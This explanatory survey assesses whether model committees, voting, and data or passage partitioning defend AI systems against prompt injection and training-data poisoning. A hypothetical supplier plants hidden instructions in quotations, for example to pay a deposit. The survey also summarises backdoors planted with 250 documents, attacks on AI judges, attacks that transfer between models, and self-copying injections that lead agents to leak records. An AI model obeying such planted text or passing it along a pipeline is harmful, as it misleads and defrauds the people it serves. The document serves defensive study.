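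In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same list of candidates, and chance decides which firm goes first. Each firm can use its own staff's ranking, which is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the candidate ranked second. If it used its own staff's ranking instead, it could often hire its first choice.

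Their theorem needs two conditions:

- When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than the second choice.
- The second firm does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because a stronger candidate may still be available.

Under these conditions, however accurate the staff are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though their average hire would be better if both relied on their staff. A firm that switches to the algorithm gets a better candidate when it picks first but leaves its rival a weaker choice, and neither firm has a reason to consider the harm to its rival.

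Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, that monoculture is "less problematic than its critics have supposed" (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026). They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be left without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in a related model of hiring.

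Hedden and Raghavan also discuss gaming, where candidates raise their scores without becoming better candidates. Gaming can be more worthwhile when all candidates face the same algorithm. But even with many algorithms, a candidate can still game one firm's algorithm. Averaging several algorithms' scores might discourage gaming, since a trick that works on only one of them would raise the average only a little.

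These arguments do less to answer the security worry. In the hiring models a fixed number of people get jobs, but a hidden instruction can steer any number of chains, from none to all. A candidate also has to spend effort on each algorithm, while the packaging supplier can copy its text without extra effort. If the text transfers, the supplier doesn't have to choose one chain to attack. Averaging protects against a trick that works on one algorithm, but an attack that transfers works on several.

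### Shared training data and poisoning

Using several models may offer little protection against data poisoning if their developers collected the same web pages. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains why a fault in shared data is hard to fix. Suppose a model gets a particular case wrong with probability $q$. If $k$ developers train on independent data, the chance that all their models get it wrong is $q^k$. For $q=10\%$ and three models, that is 0.1%. If the fault lies in data that all three share, the chance stays close to 10%. Retraining on the same data with different random settings won't help much.

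Cohen and colleagues give the example of a small group that makes up a share $p$ of the population. With $n$ training examples, the chance that the data contains nobody from the group is $(1-p)^n$. When that happens, every model trained on the data may fail on the whole group, even if its overall accuracy is high. They prove that in the worst case, only more independent data can prevent such shared failures.

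Their results concern gaps in honest data, whereas a poisoner adds material, so they apply to poisoning only by analogy, but the reasoning about shared causes still holds. Suppose a public archive such as Common Crawl has a 10% chance of picking up the packaging supplier's poisoned pages. If it does, each of three developers independently has a 50% chance of keeping enough of them to bias its model. Each model then has a 5% overall chance of being biased. If those overall risks were independent, all three models would be biased 0.0125% of the time. Because the developers share the archive, the figure is 1.25%, or 100 times as high.

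These numbers are invented. None of these studies traced the effects of one poisoned web crawl on models from several developers. Developers filter their data differently, and their post-training may weaken the effect of the poisoning in one model but not in another. But choosing models of different sizes would probably not help, since Souly and colleagues' backdoor worked at every size they tested.

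A developer that avoids the poisoned pages could still pick up their effect by training on another model's outputs. This happened with Clarke and colleagues' number lists, although both models there started as identical copies. Two models with separate web data could therefore share a fault if both learned from the same teacher model. A buyer who wants independent models would need to know which data and teachers were used to train each one. Company names may not reveal this, as the near-identical errors of the Google and Writer models suggest.

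## What does voting guarantee when each voter sees different data?

A buyer often can't tell whether two companies trained their models on the same web pages, but a developer who controls the training can split the data into separate parts, train one model on each and have the models vote. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proved that such a vote resists data poisoning. For each answer, their method calculates a number of planted examples that is too small to change it, whatever those examples contain.

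### One planted example, one vote

The developer chooses $k$, the number of parts to split the training data into. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns any example into a number, assigns each example to a part based only on its content. If the examples were dealt out in order instead, one extra example near the start would push all the later ones into different parts. The developer trains one model per part, fixing every random setting so that the same part always produces the same model. All $k$ models then vote on the answer to each question.

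The guarantee follows in four steps:

1. A planted example lands in one part and leaves the other $k-1$ parts exactly as they were.
2. The models trained on those other parts come out the same, so they vote as before.
3. The one affected model might do anything. At worst, it switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the winner's lead by two.
4. So $r$ planted examples cut the lead by at most $2r$.

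If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the result can't change as long as

$$n_1-n_2>2r$$

Suppose 50 models vote 36 to 14. Ten planted examples could at worst make the vote 26 to 24, which would leave the winner unchanged. An eleventh could produce a tie. Adding or deleting an example counts as one change, and altering an example counts as two.

The developer doesn't need clean data to use this guarantee. If the actual vote is 36 to 14 and the data contains at most ten planted examples, removing them wouldn't change the winner either, so the answer is the one that clean data would have produced. The proof covers any input, including one that contains a backdoor's trigger. But the answer can still be wrong, because the 36 models could all make the same mistake without any planted examples.

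The same proof works if the hash function uses the address of the website an example came from. All the pages of one website would then go into one part, so the packaging supplier could publish 250 articles on its own site and still change only one vote. To change more votes, it would have to spread the articles over many sites.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). The last column gives the number of planted images at which half of the test answers are still both correct and guaranteed.

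| Collection | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Planted images tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Even a unanimous vote can't tolerate more than $k/2$ planted examples, so a strong guarantee needs many parts. But more parts mean less data for each model. Digits are easy enough to classify that models trained on 20 images each can still vote well. On the photographs, going from 50 parts to 250 made the models so much worse that the guarantee shrank.

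Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) got a somewhat stronger guarantee from the same data by letting the models' training sets overlap (*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*). They split the data into $kd$ pieces and gave each piece to $d$ of $kd$ models, so each model still trains on $1/k$ of the data. With $k=50$ and $d=4$, a planted example reaches four models out of 200 instead of one out of 50.

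The attacker can corrupt the same share of voters, but the worst case is often less damaging. If one of the four already votes for the runner-up, the attacker gains nothing by corrupting it, and the lead falls by at most six instead of eight. The share of test images with a guaranteed correct answer rose by up to 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the collection, but this required training $d$ times as many models.

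### The lethal dose conjecture

Could some cleverer defence do much better? Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, think not. They conjecture that if the best possible learner needs $n$ clean examples to get an answer right, then no defence with a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate more than about

$$\text{constant}\times\frac{N}{n}$$

planted ones. The intuition is that if $N/n$ of the examples are planted, a random draw of $n$ will contain one planted example on average. A learner that needs $n$ examples can then no longer count on getting a clean set.

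Splitting the data comes close to this limit. With a million examples and a task that takes 10,000 to learn, a developer can split the data into 100 parts, each just large enough to train a model on the task. If the resulting models nearly always agree, the vote tolerates almost 50 planted examples. If the conjecture is true, no defence can tolerate more than some constant times 100, so a better method could improve on the vote only by a constant factor.

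The conjecture is proved for a few simplified tasks. In one, the learner has to memorise the answers to $m$ unrelated questions. Each question appears in about $1/m$ of the data, so a learner needs roughly $m$ examples before it is likely to have seen a particular question. As in retrieval, an attacker can change an answer that few examples cover by tampering with only those examples, which here make up about $1/m$ of the data.

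If the conjecture is right, the way to improve the defence is to use a learner that needs fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tried this by giving the voting models altered copies of their training images, a common way to get more out of a small dataset. The defence then tolerated twice as many planted images on CIFAR-10 and three times as many on a collection of traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

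### What protection against 250 documents would cost

Souly and colleagues backdoored language models with 250 documents. To guarantee that a vote withstands that many, the developer needs a lead of at least 501 votes, which requires at least 501 models even if they all agree. If the models split 80% to 20%, the developer would need 835.

Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 501 models would give each about 520 million, enough for a model of 26 million parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Even ten trillion tokens split the same way would support models of only about a billion parameters each, far smaller than the ones people now use as assistants.

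Nobody has trained such a group, but a test on images gives an idea of the loss. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) used a reduced version of ImageNet, with 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Models | Accuracy | Correct category among 100 guesses | Planted images tolerated at most | Time to classify 50,000 images |
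|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 97.0% | 0 | 14.8 seconds |
| 3 | 35.9% | 92.7% | 1 | 28.9 seconds |
| 7 | 26.0% | 88.7% | 3 | 47.2 seconds |
| 16 | 18.3% | 83.2% | 8 | 119.4 seconds |

With 16 models, accuracy had already fallen by two thirds, and the guarantee held against eight images at most. With 501 models, each would have fewer than three photographs per category. The loss is much smaller on an easier task that allows the system 100 guesses (third column).

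Unlike with digits, voting did not make up for weak models. One model trained on a sixteenth of the data was right 10.9% of the time, and 16 such models voting together were right 18.3% of the time. Wang and Feizi therefore suggest first training one model on a small part of the data, and avoiding parts that small if it does badly. The researchers made each model narrower as the number of models grew. Training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single large model, so training was not the obstacle.

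### Protection beyond the guarantee

The proof assumes that one planted example is enough to take over a model. Real attacks usually need more, so a vote can withstand many more planted examples than it guarantees. Wang and Feizi planted 32 images with a black square in the middle and a false label, four times the most that their vote of 16 models was guaranteed to withstand. The square then made the single model give the attacker's label 70% of the time, but it fooled the vote only 23% of the time. With 384 planted images, the attack succeeded about 97% of the time against the vote too. A backdoor using a single black pixel was harder to teach, and with 3,843 planted images it succeeded 81% of the time against the single model but only 2% of the time against the vote.

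Splitting the data leaves the planted share in each part about the same, but each model sees fewer planted examples. Voting helps only if the attack depends on their number and not just on their share. Souly and colleagues' backdoor does depend on the number, and it failed with 100 documents. Splitting 250 planted documents among three models would give each about 83, so the vote might well block that attack, even though the guarantee for three models covers only one document. Nobody has tested this. The attacker could respond by writing 750 documents, which isn't much more work than writing 250.

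### Splitting only the fine-tuning data

A developer can keep the parts small without ruining the models if the models have already learned most of what they need. Levine and Feizi found this with an attacker who could change the labels of images but not the images themselves. Every model could then learn general features from all the images, and needed its own part only for the labels. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models kept 89% accuracy while tolerating 392 false labels.

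In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) similarly split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of the open language model OLMo-2-1B-Instruct on each part. The copies then voted on which tool to call. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to produce a different valid call. The vote picked the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 copies in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model, but with enough processors they could run at the same time.

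This is close to the number in the 250-document attack, but the guarantee covers a different stage of training. All 500 voters started from the same pretrained model, so if the supplier had poisoned the web pages used to train it, all of them would be affected and the guarantee wouldn't apply.

Free text is also harder to protect than a choice from a list. Changing one word alters what the models write next, and if they vote on whole sentences, hardly any two will agree. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 models, each on part of a dataset that teaches assistants which answers people prefer, and had them vote on every token. With OLMo-1B and the simplest vote, one changed example couldn't affect the first six tokens of an answer, on average. With nine changed examples, that average fell to half a token.

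In practice, voting did much better than that. The researchers poisoned a tenth of the same data with attacks built around names such as Tesla and Starbucks, which is close to what the packaging supplier wants. The highest success rate against a single model was 48.9%, and voting cut it to 5.7%.

### The same idea for retrieved passages

Separating retrieved passages takes far less computation than separating training data, because it requires no training. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which runs one model on each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt the answer based on it, but not the answers based on other passages.

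For multiple-choice questions, the answers can simply vote. For open questions that wouldn't work, because "Mount Everest" and "the highest mountain is Everest" would count as different answers. RobustRAG has two ways round this:

- **Keywords.** A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It discards the rare ones and asks the model to answer the question from the rest, without showing it the passages. A planted passage can add at most one to any keyword's count, however often it repeats the word.
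- **Token probabilities.** The model writes one shared answer. At each step it predicts the next token from each passage separately, and a program adds up the probabilities. No passage can contribute more than 1 to any token's total. For long answers, if the top two tokens are too close, the program uses the token that the model would have written without any passages.

With ten usable answers and the settings for short questions, a keyword is kept only if it appears in at least two answers. If one planted article names the packaging supplier as the most reliable and no other passage mentions that supplier, the name is discarded.

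Xiang and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of questions that the system is guaranteed to answer correctly whatever the attacker writes. They used 100 questions from each collection and let the attacker plant one passage among ten. These are the results for the open model Llama-2-7B.

| Questions | Method | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
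| News, multiple choice | Vote | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| News, short answer | Keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| News, short answer | Token probabilities | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| General knowledge, short answer | Keywords | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| General knowledge, short answer | Token probabilities | 57% | 53% | 36% |

Ordinary RAG has a certified accuracy of zero, since one passage can control the whole answer. RobustRAG lost little accuracy when there was no attack, but for short answers it guarantees correctness on only about a third of the questions, whatever text the attacker writes. Llama-2-7B with RobustRAG still answered 51% to 64% of the short questions correctly under two actual attacks, one using false facts and one using commands. With this model, RobustRAG cut the success rate of the commands from more than 90% under ordinary RAG to 12% or less.

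Answers took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long, not ten times, because each run reads one short passage instead of all ten.

### PRA-RAG

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is designed to filter out planted passages before the model writes anything. The system retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It turns each group into a vector and looks for the smallest region that contains more than half of the vectors. It then takes the group at the centre and gives the model a weighted average of the vectors of that group's passages.

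If one of the eight passages is planted, 35 of the 56 groups don't contain it. Clean groups are then the majority, so the centre of the region should be one of them. With two planted passages, only 20 groups are clean, so the argument fails. The main tests have a stated poisoning rate of 20%, but 20% of eight passages is 1.6, which is rounded down to one.

In those tests, with the models Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, PoisonedRAG's false passages succeeded at most 3% of the time against PRA-RAG and 7% to 24% of the time against RobustRAG. PRA-RAG was also faster, taking about 6 seconds per answer on general-knowledge questions, compared with 27 for RobustRAG. Its accuracy under attack was higher than RobustRAG's with Vicuna but lower with Mistral. The attack still succeeded at most 3% of the time with four planted passages among 20, a case somewhat outside PRA-RAG's guarantee because slightly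 fewer than half of the groups are clean.

However, PRA-RAG's guarantee is much weaker than RobustRAG's. It limits how far planted text can move the vector that the model receives, but doesn't show that the answer stays correct. The limit is also loose. Two vectors 90 degrees apart have a similarity score of zero, and the limit averaged about 70 degrees (1.23 radians) for Mistral-7B on general-knowledge questions and reached 134 degrees for Vicuna-7B.

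The argument that the centre will be a clean group also depends on groups containing planted text lying clearly apart from the others. A planted passage that sounds unlike the genuine ones would fit that assumption, but the supplier could instead copy a real trade article and change one delivery figure, which would hardly move the vector.

### Questions that need several documents, and attackers who plant many

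Reading passages separately doesn't work when no single passage contains the answer. Suppose the clerk asks which of the suppliers certified for food packaging had the fewest late deliveries. One document lists the certificates and another lists the deliveries. A model that reads only one of them can't answer, and adding more such models doesn't help. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking a question like this into simpler ones and answering each separately, but leave this to future work.

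Larger groups help a little. In one test, with Mistral-7B on news questions, RobustRAG had lost seven percentage points of accuracy and recovered them when the model read three passages at a time. The guarantee became weaker, because a planted passage then spoils a whole group and fewer groups remain to outvote it.

Voting doesn't suit a comparison of quotations, because each supplier's quotation is the only source for that supplier's price and a majority of the others can't override it. The map-reduce design described earlier suits this task better.

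The other limit is the number of planted passages. RobustRAG's certified accuracy fell steadily as the attacker planted more, and reached zero at five out of ten passages. Xiang and colleagues think one in ten is realistic for web search, because an attacker would struggle to take over most of the top results. That seems fair for a popular question, but not for a narrow one. If the supermarket chain's archive has two articles on compostable trays, the supplier needs only three of its own to outnumber them. A group of websites like the Pravda network would also count as many separate voters.

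*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) applies partitioning earlier, in the search itself, to try to keep planted documents out of the results. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses signs of a document's reliability, such as its rank in the search results, and proves that its defence is robust under certain assumptions. Rank is useful if the search engine is hard to fool, but Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on it because attackers can manipulate it.

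### One model is enough

RobustRAG runs the same model ten times, each time on a different passage, and its guarantee doesn't depend on the runs differing in any other way. Even if the model obeyed every command it read, the attacker would get only one vote, because only one run reads the planted passage.

The proof shows what matters. If each planted item can reach $d$ of the voters, then $r$ items can cut the lead by up to $2dr$, and the result is safe only if

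$$n_1-n_2>2dr$$

With separate inputs, $d$ is 1. If ten models from ten companies all read the same ten passages, $d$ is 10, and one planted passage could cut the lead by 20. The lead can't be more than 10, so there is no guarantee even if all the models agree. The models may still resist an attack that doesn't transfer between them, but whether it transfers depends on the models and the attacker's skill.

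A developer has to separate each kind of input that an attacker can reach. Running one model on ten separate passages doesn't protect against a backdoor in the model, because all ten runs use the same parameters and can all fail if the clerk's question contains the trigger. If the training data is split instead, a planted passage can still affect every model that reads it. Separating passages is the practical choice for the supermarket chain, because it can do this with a model it already uses. Only the model's developer can split the training data, and for pretraining the loss of quality would probably be far too large.

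## Is a committee of models reading the same text harder to steer than one?

Suppose the supermarket chain has three models from different companies read every quotation and follows the majority. If each model falls to a share $p$ of attacks, and their failures are independent, an attack fools at least two of them with probability

$$M(p)=3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

At $p=10\%$ this is 2.8%, so the committee is between three and four times as hard to steer as one model.

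Earlier tests showed that many attacks transfer, however, so the failures won't be independent. Suppose half of the attacks that fool any one model fool all three. If $c$ is the share of attacks that defeat the whole committee, and $q$ is each model's chance of falling to any other attack, the majority falls with probability

$$c+(1-c)\,M(q)$$

Here $c$ is 5%, and $q$ has to be about 5.3% to keep each model's overall rate at 10%. Attacks then succeed against the majority 5.8% of the time. The shared attacks account for 5 of those 5.8 percentage points, and adding more models won't remove those 5 points if the same attacks also work on the new models.

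Voting can help the attacker. If each of three models independently falls for 70% of attacks, the majority falls for 78%. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, a majority of independent voters does better than a single voter if each is right more than half the time, and worse if each is usually wrong.

### Majority, unanimity and the veto

The chain also needs a rule for how many votes an order requires. The table uses the same three models, each with a 10% failure rate, and assumes that talking a model out of an order is as easy as talking it into one.

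| Votes needed to approve an order | Attacker forces an approval, independent failures | The same, half of failures shared | Attacker blocks an approval, independent failures | The same, half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 27.1% | 19.2% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 5.0% | 27.1% | 19.2% |

Requiring all three votes gives every model a veto. This makes a false approval very unlikely if failures are independent, but an attacker who wants to stop an order has to fool only one model. The packaging supplier may want to do this if it holds the current contract and that contract continues until the committee agrees on a replacement. Any disagreement among the models would then let it keep the contract.

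Attackers have already practised making the models on a committee disagree. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) describes a public contest on the website Kaggle in which participants wrote short essays for several AI judges and tried to make the judges' scores diverge. The winning entry combined a string of rare words with a command to output a fixed score.

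A chain can reduce the damage from blocking by sending split votes to a person. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes a working committee that does this while helping to run research on a search engine. GPT-5.2, Gemini Pro 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each receive the same information and vote on which idea to try next and whether to keep a change to the code. In the small fraction of cases where they disagree on direction, a scientist reads their reasons and decides. A single model handles routine work.

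That committee faced no attacker. If the chain's three models fail independently, 27% of attacks would split the vote and reach a person, while 0.1% would fool all three and raise no alarm. If half of the failures are shared, 14% would split the vote and 5% would fool all three. The buyer would also have to settle the split votes without relying on the planted text, and an attacker who caused enough of them could make the committee too much trouble to keep.

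### Committees of AI judges under attack

Maloyan and Namiot tested committees of AI judges, models that score or compare pieces of writing or code, against injected text. They attacked five judges on four tasks, with 50 inputs per task, and counted an attack as successful if it moved a score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. The committees combined models with different designs.

| Injected text | Single judges, lowest to highest | Committee of five | Committee of seven |
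|---|---|---|---|
| A plain command | 29.8–66.7% | 18.7% | 12.4% |
| Rare words, then a command | 25.3–55.5% | 15.3% | 10.2% |
| A command in misleading context | 38.5–67.7% | 22.5% | 15.8% |
| Text revised by a genetic search | 42.9–73.8% | 26.8% | 19.3% |

At face value, these results strongly favor committees, but the paper names only five judges yet reports results for committees of seven. It also doesn't list the members of any committee.

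The results for five models are hard to reconcile with the five judges it does name. Take the plain command, which is the same for every judge. It succeeded against the individual judges 57.5%, 66.7%, 60.1%, 32.4% and 29.8% of the time. If they failed independently, it would fool at least three of them 49% of the time, far more than the reported 18.7%. The lowest possible figure comes from supposing that the command always fools either exactly two judges or all five. The rates add up to 2.465 judges fooled on average, so the chance $P$ of fooling a majority must satisfy

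$$2(1-P)+5P\ge 2.465$$

which gives at least 15.5%. The reported figure is close to this minimum, although the paper also found that attacks transferred well between the open models. Perhaps the committees contained other, tougher models, or perhaps the researchers counted success differently for committees.

The committees also needed 60% agreement, or five votes out of seven, to reach a decision. An attack that left a committee without a decision may have counted as a failure, even though a supplier could profit from it. The researchers tuned their strongest attack using feedback from individual models and did not report attacks optimised to win a committee's vote.

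*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026), a doctoral thesis, gives the same committee figures for the strongest attack, but its table is adapted from the earlier paper, so it isn't a replication. The attack succeeded 39.4% of the time against a committee of three models and 42.9% of the time against the best single judge, Claude 3 Opus. Both figures have a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points, so the test shows no clear benefit from using three models over the best one.

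The thesis reports that larger committees have a benefit of 47 to 55 percentage points, but this is relative to Gemma-3-4B, the judge that attacks succeeded against most often. Relative to Claude 3 Opus, the benefit is 16 to 24 points. Maloyan acknowledges that Condorcet's theorem can't explain the result by itself, because the strongest attack succeeded against the open judges more than half the time. He suggests that models with different designs make less correlated errors. If the committee consisted of the five named judges, that can't be the whole explanation, since even fully independent errors would give much higher attack success rates than he reports.

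### The committee against its best member

A buyer who can afford three models could instead use only the best one, which may be harder to steer than the committee. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the Arena, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Qwen3 VL. If these three models formed a committee and failed independently, the attacks would work on a majority of them 25% of the time, ten times as often as on Opus alone, because the other two could outvote Opus.

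The failures may overlap more than that. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports that injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1. The attacks that worked on the strongest model were roughly a subset of those that worked on weaker ones. If the Arena models' failures were fully nested, every attack that fooled Gemini would also fool Qwen, and a majority vote would be fooled as often as Gemini is.

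| Arrangement | Falls if failures are independent | Falls if failures are nested |
|---|---|---|
| Opus alone | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| One of the three, picked at random | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Majority of the three | 25% | 45% |
| All three must agree | 0.6% | 2.5% |

If Opus, Gemini and Qwen must all agree, forcing a decision can't be easier than it is with Opus alone, because the attacker still has to fool Opus. But an attacker can block a decision by fooling any one of the three. If blocking were as easy as forcing, an attacker could block 75% of decisions when the models fail independently, or 53% when every attack that fools a stronger model also fools the weaker ones. Most of that weakness would come from Gemini and Qwen.

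Assuming the models fail independently, a majority vote would match Opus only if attacks succeeded against each of the other two models no more than about 14% of the time. A simple majority therefore suits models of similar strength, and *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* explicitly assumes similar strength. Giving Opus's vote more weight could improve the result, but if it had enough weight to overrule the other two, Opus would be deciding alone.

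Even when nobody is attacking, a committee is hard to make more accurate than its best member. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on how two statements relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people.

| Set of 1,000 questions | Majority of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
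| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy by voting. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 questions; if their errors were independent, we would expect less than one such question. By the formula for correlated errors given earlier, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and the first five alone were equivalent to nearly as many. More complex ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual result and the one expected from independent judges, even when the weighting used the correct answers.

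However, Kohli identified the best model after marking the answers, and a buyer has to choose beforehand. The best model was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. The nine models averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the committee beat a random choice by more than four percentage points on average. A committee can help a buyer who has no good way to tell which model is best. A buyer comparing models' resistance to injection can at least consult published tests, though these have limits.

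### Programs written several times

Engineers have used the same idea in software since the 1970s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a majority vote decides the output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a missile-launch program written by different programmers and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance.

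In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated that experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed 200 screening tests. They then ran these 48 on a million random inputs and calculated how every possible trio would have done under a majority vote.

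Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, and trios on 131. One program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it, that average would be about 173, so much of the gain comes from outvoting one bad program.

The rest of the failures overlapped heavily. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. This mistake appeared in programs by different agents and in all three languages. When two programs in a trio share it, the third can't correct them.

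Voting still helped. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, and no vote can improve on those, but the screening tests couldn't identify them. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has only about an 8% chance of failing any of 200 random tests. A single program picked at random had a 56% chance of a perfect record, and a vote among three had a 68% chance.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across a wider range of tasks. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages. After they removed solutions that failed basic tests, 88% of single solutions were fully correct. Majority votes raised this to 90% with three solutions and 91% with five. These gains were 43% and 44%, respectively, of what they would have been if failures had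 been independent.

Mixing models helped most. With five solutions, the least similar pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the possible improvement, while a single model achieved only 24%. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt style made hardly any difference, so a chain that asks one model the same question in three ways shouldn't count on three independent answers. But no combination beat the strongest single model, GPT-OSS, whose solutions were correct 98% of the time, compared with 97% for the best pairing.

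### When the attacker chooses the input

Ron and colleagues drew their inputs at random, so a shared mistake that affected 419 inputs in a million did little harm. An attacker who found one of those inputs could submit it repeatedly, and any trio with two affected programs would fail every time. Nogueira and colleagues also found that failures overlapped more on difficult inputs, such as values at the limits of what a problem allows.

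Taking several answers from one model and keeping the most common one can correct random errors, but injected text makes the attacker's answer more likely in every run. *SecInfer* (2025) tested this kind of voting on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. A handwritten attack succeeded 54% to 87% of the time without a defence, depending on the task, and 34% to 45% of the time with voting. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) also found that voting over repeated answers gave limited protection, and that having another model check the answer worked better.

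*SecInfer* proposes a different vote, in which the model answers under several system prompts and software discards any answer that isn't valid for the user's question before counting the rest. This reduced attack success to 2% or less in the main tests. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't work when the attacker's answer is also valid. The packaging supplier's attack is such a case, because the clerk asked for the name of a supplier and the attacker's answer is one.

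Different models can also fall for the same text, even when it is very simple. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judge models on answers with no real content. GPT-4o accepted punctuation alone as an answer up to 35% of the time, and two large open models, from Meta and Alibaba, accepted a stock phrase that normally introduces reasoning 60% to 90% of the time.

An attacker can look for such shared weaknesses. *ObliInjection* (2025) describes a program that tunes planted text on one or more practice models and then tries it on others. Text tuned with GPT-4o's output probabilities succeeded 87.3% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A supplier facing a committee could similarly test each draft on several practice models and keep only those that fool a majority.

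The few Arena attacks that had worked on Opus give a rough idea of how often such a text might succeed. Suppose a text works half the time on Opus and 44% of the time on each of two other models, the lowest rates for those attacks. If the outcomes were otherwise independent, it would work on at least two of the three models 44% of the time. The committee would still make such a text harder to find, because the supplier would have to practise on three models instead of one.

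## Does an injection spread when models pass work to one another?

In a pipeline, each model does part of a task and passes its output to the next, unlike a committee, where every model reads the same text and gives its own answer. Most models in a pipeline never read the original document, but an injection in it can still reach them through an earlier model's output. By then it looks like a message from another model in the pipeline.

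### From the reader to the coordinator

Suppose the supermarket chain splits its purchasing work among three agents. A reader summarises each quotation, an analyst compares the summaries with the chain's delivery log and recommends a supplier, and a coordinator places the order and schedules any payments. The packaging supplier hides a line in its quotation saying that buyers must first pay a deposit into a certain account.

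The reader may ignore this line, or drop it to keep the summary short. If the reader includes it, the analyst receives a plain statement that the supplier requires a deposit, without the white text and odd wording that might have revealed the attack. The analyst then lists the deposit among the next steps. The coordinator has not received the quotation, and its job is to carry out the analyst's recommendations.

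If the reader passes the line on with probability $r$, the analyst does so with probability $a$, and the coordinator then pays with probability $c$, the attack succeeds with probability

$$P=r\times a\times c$$

Suppose a single agent that read the quotation itself would pay 4% of the time. If $r=50\%$, $a=80\%$ and the coordinator also pays 4% of the time when the injection reaches it, the pipeline pays only 1.6% of the time. If the coordinator trusts the other agents and pays 60% of the time when the injection reaches it, the pipeline pays 24% of the time. A pipeline can therefore be harder or easier to steer than one agent, and much depends on how far each agent trusts the one before it.

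### Injections that copy themselves

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) planted text that made each agent copy it into its own output, much like a computer virus. The text also gave each agent a task suited to its role. In the data-theft test, a document-reading agent picked up the text, a second agent added private records to it, and a coding agent wrote a program to send the records out. In the other attacks, the last agent did not copy the text, so the user saw only a malicious link or a false claim.

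The tests used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which are now long out of date. When all the agents could see the full message history, copying the injected text from agent to agent made scams, malware and false content about 14% more successful on GPT-4o and roughly tripled their success on GPT-3.5. Success was about 20% lower when agents saw only part of the history, because the injection stopped spreading if one agent dropped the text. With only part of the history visible, text that wasn't copied rarely got past the second agent.

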